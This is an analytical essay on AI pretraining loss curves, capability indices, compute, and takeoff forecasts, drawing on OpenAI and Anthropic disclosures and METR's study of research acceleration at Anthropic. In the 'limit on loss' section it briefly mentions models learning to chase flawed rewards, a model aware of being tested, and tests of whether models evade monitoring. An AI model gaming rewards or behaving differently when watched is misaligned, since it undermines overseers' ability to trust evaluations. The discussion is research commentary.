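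### An age of scaling built on research

"Scaling alone", taken strictly, is a poor description of progress from 2020 to 2025, because developers also changed how they trained models. They changed the balance between model size and data, filtered their text better, adopted mixtures of experts and, near the end of the period, added a new kind of reinforcement learning. Even the lower estimates of efficiency gains imply that a model trained with 2020 methods would have needed many times as much compute to match later models.

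The broad sense of "scaling" fits better, because growing compute made most of these methods worthwhile and was probably the largest single source of gains at the frontier. But someone had to invent each method before it could be scaled, so even in this sense scaling alone does not explain the progress.

Sutskever's division into ages of research and scaling is partly right. The transformer, the most valuable idea in Gundlach and colleagues' account, dates from 2017, in his first age of research, and much of its value appeared only when companies scaled it up. But researchers kept finding better ways to select and prepare text throughout his age of scaling, so his contrast is too sharp for data. Because companies never stopped making smaller improvements, a return to research in his sense would have to mean a search for another idea as important as the transformer.

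## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss figures show

For most of the dispute over pretraining, outsiders could only guess at the losses of commercial models. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs within two weeks of each other, and Microsoft published a figure in the days between. OpenAI's loss changed little between 2023 and late 2025, while its models became far more capable, and then fell steeply in 2026. Neither company published the compute used for each model, so the figures are only an indirect test of scaling in the strict sense.

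### OpenAI's curve

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published a graph of its models' losses since GPT-3.5, along with the essay in which Jakub Pachocki called loss the best single measure of progress. OpenAI measured the losses on its own code, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed snapshot kept out of training. The first two values below come from Pachocki's essay, and Microsoft reported the value for its own model. The others come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic.

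| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| MAI-2 (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 2.27 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased OpenAI model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

Each figure is for the pretrained base model, before any reinforcement learning (RL). Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 was measured on different text with a different tokenizer, so it can't be compared with these figures.

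Pachocki matches levels of loss to abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make productive use of written reasoning. Below a loss of 0.8, OpenAI's models became much better at cybersecurity and mathematics. The company had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and they began to solve some when it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them. The unreleased model's loss is about as far above 0.70 as it is below GPT-6.2 Astra's.

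Microsoft measured MAI-2's loss on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said the numbers are directly comparable because the two companies use the same tokenizer. In a statement that thezvi quotes, he put MAI-2 in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A second company had therefore reached a loss well below GPT-4.5's.

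### A plateau, then a steep fall

OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. thezvi concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models. This is the best evidence so far for Sutskever's 2024 claim that the results of pretraining had plateaued, at least at OpenAI.

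But OpenAI's choices could also have produced the plateau. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and scaling laws don't predict a lower loss from a smaller run with the same recipe. GPT-4.5 did have a lower loss than the models released around it. If OpenAI was matching GPT-4's loss with cheaper models in the meantime, its pretraining was improving in a way the graph can't show.

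Loss began falling again with GPT-5.3 in early 2026. GPT-5.5 only brought it back to about the level of GPT-4.5, but later models went much lower. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate.

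The factor of seven is rough. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR's estimates range from four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. OpenAI's graph covers 13 models, and the second line is based on those from a few months of 2026. The first line averages the large drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with the near-plateau that followed. Cotra and Denain left the unreleased model out of their fit, so its low loss didn't make the second line steeper.

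Pachocki attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to AI systems automating the work. He says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models, though. He doesn't separate the effect of research from that of compute, so his account doesn't show how much scaling alone contributed. The fall is strong evidence against the idea that pretraining had stopped producing gains. It is consistent with both Oriol Vinyals's optimism about pretraining in 2025 and Sutskever's view that companies would have to find a new recipe.

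OpenAI published the losses its models reached but not the losses it had forecast for them, so the published figures don't test the scaling law. For GPT-4.5, outsiders now have the actual loss, 0.876, but still can't check the team's claim that it had fallen as predicted.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" but argues that it misses much of what makes a model capable. His evidence sets pretraining loss beside AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). 机器之心 gives these values:

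| Model | Loss on the developer's own test | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
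| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Claude model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss figures aren't directly comparable, because each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units. Anthropic's lower figures therefore don't mean that Claude predicts text better than OpenAI's models.

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 22 points. The three Sonnet models have nearly the same loss, but their scores span more than 10 points. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's statement that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound." A strong pretrained model is at least fairly capable, but a weaker one with more or better RL may outperform it.

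Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and o3 gives some support to both sides of the debate. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss only 0.028 lower, which suggests that a larger pretraining run was still worthwhile, although OpenAI may also have improved its later training. But o3 scored 12 points more than GPT-4.5, with a loss barely lower than GPT-4o's. On this index, RL in 2024 and 2025 added more than twice as many points as a much larger pretraining run. Some of the RL gains came from new methods and some from more compute, and only the latter count as scaling in the broad sense.

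The relation between loss and score isn't stable in 2026 either. If each 0.028 drop in loss still raised the score by 10 points, the score would have risen by about 50 points from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra. It rose by 27, including any gains from RL over that period. Among Claude models, Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower. An unreleased model from August 2026 had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a slightly lower score (175.8 against 177.4).

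AECI is an imperfect measure of ability, and a one-point gain at the top of the scale may not represent the same improvement as one at the bottom. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the publicly available one, so the table is not enough to determine which company was ahead. This difference matters less when comparing models from the same company, and those are the comparisons Kaplan's argument relies on.

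### Why the index didn't speed up

According to Techkoll, METR found no matching break in ECI or in its own capability index, though benchmark scores should have risen faster if pretraining was improving seven times as fast in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* does find a 90% acceleration in the best ECI score, but dates it to April 2024, when OpenAI's pretraining loss was flat and reasoning models were about to arrive.

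Researchers at METR suggested a reason in a note of December 5, which the group had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual papers. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Benchmark scores depend on both, because the indices don't limit how many tokens models use. OpenAI may have improved mainly its models' use of extra tokens in 2024 and 2025 and mainly their prediction in 2026, which would have kept its scores rising at much the same pace. This hypothesis fits Epoch AI's expectation that RL's advantage over pretraining would shrink once RL was no longer cheap to scale.

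The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist had already used ECI alone to examine the companies separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread with much later additions. OpenAI's best score began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's change may reflect the same move to large-scale RL that OpenAI had made earlier.

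The loss figures support this account well for OpenAI, whose loss was flat when its scores began rising faster, but less well for Anthropic. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its scores began rising faster between those dates, so better pretraining may have contributed.

### How much compute the fall was worth

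A scaling law can turn a fall in loss into an equivalent increase in compute. Under the 2020 compute law, loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), so going from 0.91 to 0.76 is equivalent to

(0.91/0.76)^(1/0.05) ≈ 37

times as much compute. Suppose instead that the test text has a floor of 0.5, and that the part of the loss above it falls as C^(−0.154), the rate that DeepMind's published formula implies. The factor is then

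(0.41/0.26)^(1/0.154) ≈ 19.

Both results are estimates that rely on exponents from experiments on web text with other tokenizers, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether those exponents apply to its code. Even with the right exponent, the factor would describe effective compute, which includes better methods and data. OpenAI might have reached the same loss with 37 times as many operations, or with five times as many and methods and data that made training seven times as efficient.

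The floor is the weakest part, since the figure of 0.5 is only an assumption. Keeping the exponent at 0.154 and changing the floor gives very different answers:

| Assumed floor | Compute equivalent of going from 0.91 to 0.76 |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 6 times |
| 0.50 | 19 times |
| 0.60 | 73 times |
| 0.65 | 270 times |

OpenAI doesn't know how low loss can go either. Pachocki expects progress to look slower as models approach that limit, but he expects each small reduction in loss to bring a larger gain in intelligence. Extending a straight line through the 2026 losses is therefore a poor way to predict how long loss can keep falling.

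GPT-4.5, trained with an estimated ten times GPT-4's compute, allows a rough check on both formulas. For that increase, the 2020 law predicts a loss of 0.81, and the version with a floor of 0.5 predicts 0.79. The actual loss was 0.876, which the formulas predict for only about twice GPT-4's compute. Either the exponents are too large for this text, or GPT-4.5's training fell short, or the two models' figures aren't strictly comparable. If the exponents are too large, the fall to 0.76 corresponds to a larger increase in compute than the illustrations suggest.

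Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, both co-founders of Anthropic, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. That limit of 10²⁶ FLOP is less than five times the outside estimates for GPT-4 and less than half of those for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 scored more than 30 points lower on the AECI than the 2026 Claude models in the table. According to Willison (2025), Anthropic said in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't a 10²⁶ FLOP model either and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger.

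Kaplan's explanation is that algorithmic progress has been fast enough to account for most of the growth in ability. He thinks a developer might even stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run. If the disclosure is accurate, it is the strongest evidence from 2026 that scaling in the strict sense is not the main source of gains, at least at Anthropic. It is also a change from the models released up to March 2025, for which Mertens and colleagues found that compute explained most of frontier performance.

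Anthropic still depends on compute, despite this figure. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all need so much of it. A total for one training run can leave out the compute used for the trial runs that produced the recipe and for the models that generated some of the training text. Outsiders can't check the disclosure, and it supports Anthropic's existing position that the legal threshold for frontier models should be lower. State laws in California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and Anthropic has wanted it lowered to 10²⁵ since June 2026.

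### Doubts about the measurement

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this. Suppose the newer tokenizer fits 5% more code into each token. A model that predicts the code equally well would then have a 5% higher loss per token, so GPT-4's 0.91 would become about 0.96 on the new scale. The graph would understate the progress between the two models by about 0.05. With the correction, GPT-4.5's gain would be equivalent under the 2020 law to nearly six times the compute, rather than about two. The correction can't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

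Suleyman suggests that laboratories report bits per byte, which is a model's total loss on a text, in bits, divided by the text's length in bytes. The number of bytes doesn't depend on the tokenizer, so differences between tokenizers wouldn't distort comparisons. At four bytes per token, for example, a loss of 0.76 nats per token is about 0.27 bits per byte. Companies would still need a shared test text, and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's test text is a special case.

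The test set is small, but its size matters less than the kind of text it contains. Every model is tested on the same text, so an unusually easy sample would lower all the losses together, and chance is unlikely to produce a large fall across several models in a row. Pachocki warns that losses on code would be a poor guide to GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those models were trained on. If OpenAI put more code like its own into the training text in 2026, the test would overstate the progress of newer models, because their loss would fall faster than they improved in general.

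thezvi reports that Toby Ord worries the shape of the graph is an artifact of how OpenAI measured loss. thezvi doubts this but doesn't rule it out. Anthropic's curve is a partial check because it uses different text and models. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.02 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, then by 0.025 in the seven months to the newest unreleased model, or about twice as fast. METR also sees Anthropic's loss falling faster in 2026, but finds the change less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had fallen more steadily before. An artifact in OpenAI's test could therefore explain some of the sharpness of the bend, but probably not all of it.

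It is harder to tell whether lower loss caused the new abilities. thezvi accepts that the mathematical results arrived with the model at 0.76, but points out that nearly everything about these models improves over time, so any two measures of progress will be correlated. Pachocki's case is stronger because OpenAI has long posed open problems to its models, so the test stayed much the same while the models changed. But the upgraded model may also have had more or better RL, and Kaplan's figures show how much that can matter. MAI-2 could provide a fairer comparison. Its base model has about the same loss as GPT-5.6 Sol's, so a large difference in ability between the finished products would have to come from something the loss doesn't measure.

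### A limit on loss

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits set by loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can monitor and understand AI behavior well enough, for example by developing a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning. He proposed no first limit and no date, as PYMNTS notes. Kaplan objects that a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. It would also be easy to evade, because a laboratory could make its loss look worse by changing how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining. This would have almost no commercial cost, since customers don't pay for a low loss. Kaplan also worries that developers would turn to smaller pretrained models with very heavy RL, where a flawed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits, the score for misaligned behavior fell from 3.19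 for its small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, but Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the model most aware of being tested. He would keep loss as an early warning and add ability scores taken after RL, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. His objection to using loss alone is convincing, but Pachocki had already allowed for other measurements, so the two differ mainly over how much weight to give loss.

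## What the dispute implies for takeoff forecasts

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level at AI research to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about when it will start and how long it will last. Many of their models rely on scaling in the broad sense, counting compute used for any method that works, and most also allow for better methods. If extra compute brings smaller gains than it used to, the forecast dates change, though not always to later ones.

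### From compute to dates

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, built the best-known compute-centered forecasting model in 2020. She estimated how much compute it would take to train a model that could transform the economy using 2020 algorithms. Her low estimate, about 10²⁴ FLOP, came from the computing a human brain does between birth and adulthood. Her high estimate, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, came from the computing that all animal nervous systems did over evolution. She put most of her probability between the two. She then projected hardware prices, algorithmic efficiency and spending to find when a developer could afford each amount. Her median forecast was 2050.

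The compute requirement is the weak point, because nobody knows how much compute is enough. Even if effective compute grew 15-fold a year, it would take more than 14 years to get from her low estimate to her high one. GPT-4's estimated compute was already well above the low estimate.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model added feedback, with AI speeding up progress once it can do some research tasks, before it can do all of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as an early formal treatment of takeoff. Davidson measured takeoff from the point when AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to the point when it could do all of them, and his central estimate was about three years. In his model, a larger gap in effective compute between those two points means a longer takeoff.

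Another approach is to extend a trend in what models can do. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success. A horizon of eight hours would have to double 4.4 times to reach a month of work, or 167 hours. That would take about two and a half years if the horizon doubles every seven months, as METR originally estimated in 2025, or a year and a half if it doubles every four months.

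A trend model doesn't need an estimate of how much compute is enough, but it assumes that whatever drove the trend will continue. Its forecast also depends on the choice of curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributed this to reasoning models. If reinforcement learning gave a one-time boost, the steeper curve is a poor guide to later years.

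The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses the trend in time horizons to estimate when AI could take over a laboratory's coding. Its model then estimates how much faster research would go as AI also became better at choosing experiments. The speed of takeoff in this model depends mostly on automated research, but also on compute for training and running experiments.

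### If compute growth slows

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to one of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use. Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that this growth was physically possible through 2030. In its central estimates, power was the tightest limit, allowing a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's estimated compute, if developers spread the work over several sites. Chip production would allow about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

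Latency sets a higher limit, of 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP. Training updates must happen one after another, and each takes a minimum time because data has to pass through every layer of the network and between chips. Larger batches let more chips work at once, but beyond some size they stop making training more efficient. This limits how much compute a run can use if it has to finish within several months, however many chips the developer owns.

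Companies may also be unwilling to pay for the chips. Cunningham and colleagues mention the possibility that AI investment will "run out of GDP" if economic growth can't keep up with it. They also cite a report by *The Economist* that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years.

The effect on a forecast is easy to calculate. If compute grows by a factor of c each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of a, then a thousandfold increase in effective compute takes

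ln 1,000 / ln(c × a) years.

| Compute, yearly growth | Algorithms, yearly growth | Effective compute, yearly growth | Years to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3 times | 15 times | 2.6 |
| 1.5 times | 3 times | 4.5 times | 4.6 |
| 1.5 times | 1.3 times | 2 times | 10.1 |
| 1.5 times | 9 times | 13.5 times | 2.7 |

In the second row, growth in compute falls sharply, but the wait is only two years longer because algorithms keep improving at the old rate. That assumption may be too optimistic, since researchers need compute to test new ideas, and Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the explained gain from better algorithms depended on large scale. In the third row, algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, with both measured on a logarithmic scale, and the wait is about ten years.

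In a 2025 paper on time horizons, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker argued that slower growth in compute would delay AI progress. Both compute and the time horizon had grown at steady rates since 2019. In their model, algorithmic progress also comes from spending on compute, so growth in the horizon must be proportional to growth in compute. Using OpenAI's projections of its own compute, they found that models would reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability about seven years later than the simple trend implied. The model assumes that AI can't create a feedback loop by speeding up research without more compute, so its results aren't evidence against such a loop.

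The fourth row describes such a loop. If AI sped up algorithmic progress from threefold to ninefold a year, which is twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, that would cancel nearly all the delay from slower compute growth. The range from 2.7 to 10 years comes entirely from different assumptions about algorithms, with compute growing at the same slow rate.

The size of the largest training run may also be becoming a poor measure of progress. Anthropic's co-founders said that most of the company's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, although Epoch AI's limits would allow runs thousands of times larger by 2030. A forecaster who judged those models only by the size of their training runs would have expected much less from them.

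### What follows if Sutskever is right

Sutskever argues that today's methods will keep improving but lack something important. If he is right, a compute-centered model could still estimate when developers will be able to afford a given amount of training with known methods, but that training might not be enough at any affordable scale. The arrival date of advanced AI would then depend on when somebody has the missing idea.

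Such a date is later than the compute models imply and much harder to predict. If, for illustration, researchers had a 7% chance each year of finding the idea, the median wait would be about ten years, but there would be a 30% chance of waiting less than five years and a 23% chance of waiting more than 20. The pace of data center construction would not show when the discovery was near. Sutskever's range of 5 to 20 years is wide for the same reason.

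The takeoff could also be more sudden. Companies would keep building data centers for their existing methods, so a better way of learning could arrive when there was already plenty of hardware to run it on, and the longer it took to arrive, the more hardware there would be. If it were worth a thousandfold increase in effective compute, developers could make 2.6 years of progress, at the rates in the table's first row, in the time it takes to train one new model. Someone who expects a late takeoff for Sutskever's reasons should therefore expect less time to adjust once it begins.

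New methods usually need further development after they first appear. The transformer's advantage grew as companies scaled it up, and researchers spent years improving it. Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that a system that works very well normally follows others that work fairly well, which gives competitors and the public some notice. This is a good reason to doubt an overnight jump in capabilities, but it is less reassuring if the early versions appear inside one secretive company and much larger computers are ready for the next version.

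If the bottleneck is ideas, a forecaster should give more weight to how well AI does research than to the number of chips. The effect on the timing of takeoff is unclear. AI systems could test far more research ideas than people can, which would make takeoff come sooner. But if models generalize as badly as Sutskever says, they may be worst at the kind of research that would improve their generalization.

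Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by separating narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are valuable across the economy. AI might speed up well-defined optimization, where a program can check the result, without becoming much better at work that needs judgment. They also allow for spillovers, since a narrow system optimizing for a benchmark might find a far more sample-efficient way to learn. In that case, scaling today's models would lead to Sutskever's missing ingredient, even though the models themselves lacked it.

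### When progress feeds itself

Progress can slow down even if machines do all the research, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Cunningham and colleagues make this point against the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, so "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion."

Whether progress accelerates depends on the return to research, r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the amount of research AI can do on the same chips. If r is greater than 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last and progress accelerates, while if r is less than 1, progress slows down.

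In the simplest version of the model, doubling the effort doubles the rate of discovery for a given state of knowledge, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes 12 months and r is 2, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and infinitely many would fit into less than three and a half years. If r is 0.5, the next three take 24, 48 and 96 months. Real progress can't become infinite, so r must fall at some point, but progress could accelerate greatly before then.

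AI does only part of the research today. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if

r × (research gain per unit of capability) × (capability gain per unit of efficiency) > 1,

where they measure efficiency and research effort on a logarithmic scale. For capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

They take r to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that raising effective compute by a factor of 2.7, one natural-log unit, adds about 6.5 points to a model's score. The condition then requires each extra point to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15% more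 productive.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues use a 2026 Anthropic survey in which engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in early 2025. At that time, the evidence that AI helped engineers at all was inconclusive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. With these numbers, the product of the three quantities is a little over half of what a self-sustaining acceleration needs.

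This is not very reassuring, because the result depends on which of several poor estimates one uses. The calculation assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, which is an estimate for pretraining alone. With Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold for the whole training process, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7% per point, so the same survey would put Anthropic above it. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point.

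The 9% is also an average over the whole period, and the effect is probably growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, based on Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

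In a July 2026 note for METR, two researchers who co-wrote the Cunningham paper call its calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Each round of AI self-improvement takes time, even when the feedback loop is strong. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay between an improvement in AI and the better research it leads to separately from the loop's strength. Developers have to train a better system and put it to work before it can help build its successor. Two companies with equally strong loops could therefore accelerate at very different speeds if one needs a month for each round and the other a year.

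### Is compute the bottleneck?

AI can supply more research labor, but testing a new training method also requires chips to run experiments. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and other development work. If labor and compute can't easily replace each other, a million automated researchers could spend most of their time waiting for results.

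In a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses, the rate of software progress is proportional to

(labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

In this model, ten times as much labor with the same compute makes progress 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it 12.6 times as fast. Fixed compute therefore slows the loop but never stops it. If labor and compute are harder to substitute for each other, the gain from extra labor levels off at a ceiling that only more compute can raise. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily companies substitute one for the other, but their findings were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could randomly vary the labor and compute it gives its research teams. This would be expensive, so they also suggest asking managers how much faster they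 would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

A shortage of training compute could stop the loop even if experiments needed no compute. The appendix to the Cunningham paper gives an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithm quality and T is training compute. If T is 100 and A rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000. After that, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more compute. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that many past gains depended on scale, the real relationship may be partly like this, and automated researchers could find excellent methods that nobody yet has enough hardware to benefit from.

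AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute for one of them to almost nothing. Training becomes only about twice as efficient, and further work on that step would save little more. Other improvements have a fixed limit. If the code that runs on the chips uses 50% of their capacity, perfect code can only double the speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts," which could look like the start of a takeoff and then fade.

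The compute available to a company isn't fixed, however. More capable models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and better data. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic loop to be slower than the software one, but it can relieve a bottleneck while the company keeps improving its algorithms. A forecast that holds compute constant therefore understates how far the process can go over several years, unless power supply, politics or investors limit the growth in compute.

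### METR's study inside Anthropic

Most of these arguments lacked data from inside a leading company until November 5, 2026, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined training compute, staffing, records of algorithmic efficiency and unreleased models' scores, and interviewed about 15 people.

Their main conclusion was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. In passages that thezvi quotes, METR says the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

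METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. This is the best evidence so far that automated research is already changing the pace of progress, and that forecasters can't rely on compute trends alone. Training compute could still be growing quickly and contributing as much as before, even if its growth hasn't sped up.

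If a model's score rises with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the pace of improvement means squaring the annual growth factor of effective compute. Suppose physical compute had been growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grew 15-fold. Doubling the pace would then require 225-fold growth a year, and if physical compute still grew fivefold, efficiency would have to grow 45-fold. At an acceleration of 1.3, the low end of METR's range, efficiency would have to grow only about sevenfold. The study's uncertainty therefore covers both modest and extraordinary improvements in algorithms.

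The result also depends on the method of analysis and on whether unreleased models are included. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and that including models from other companies lowers the figure to 1.4. thezvi grants that the public models alone could support a different account, with a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate. Anthropic's earlier estimate, in the documentation for Haiku 5.5, was 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included newer internal models.

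Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarizes METR's account of how its figure could be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress in the baseline period may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. The figure could also be too low if AI takes over more research tasks. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence because the answers took little effort to give and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

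Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic accelerated but disputes METR's 80% figure for AI's share. He argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to also give them more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from compute for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for growth in R&D compute brings AI's share below 50%. This is plausible under Greenblatt's formula. When labor and compute grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli's argument depends on how much Anthropic increased its R&D compute, and the incentive is only indirect evidence of an increase.

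Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public must rely on METR's judgment more than it considers ideal, and that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing exactly what drove the speedup would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, and was commercially sensitive. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

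METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute that would stop further progress within 12 months. This counts against the view that a shortage of compute will soon hold back AI's ability to speed up its own development. But METR wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it might.

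### The dates people give now

In a survey METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median probability of 20% to a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute by 2029, and skilled forecasters gave 8%. A little over a year later, METR estimated a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic. A threefold acceleration now looks more likely than those probabilities suggested, although the survey and the later estimate don't measure the same thing, and one company's benchmark scores can't resolve the forecast.

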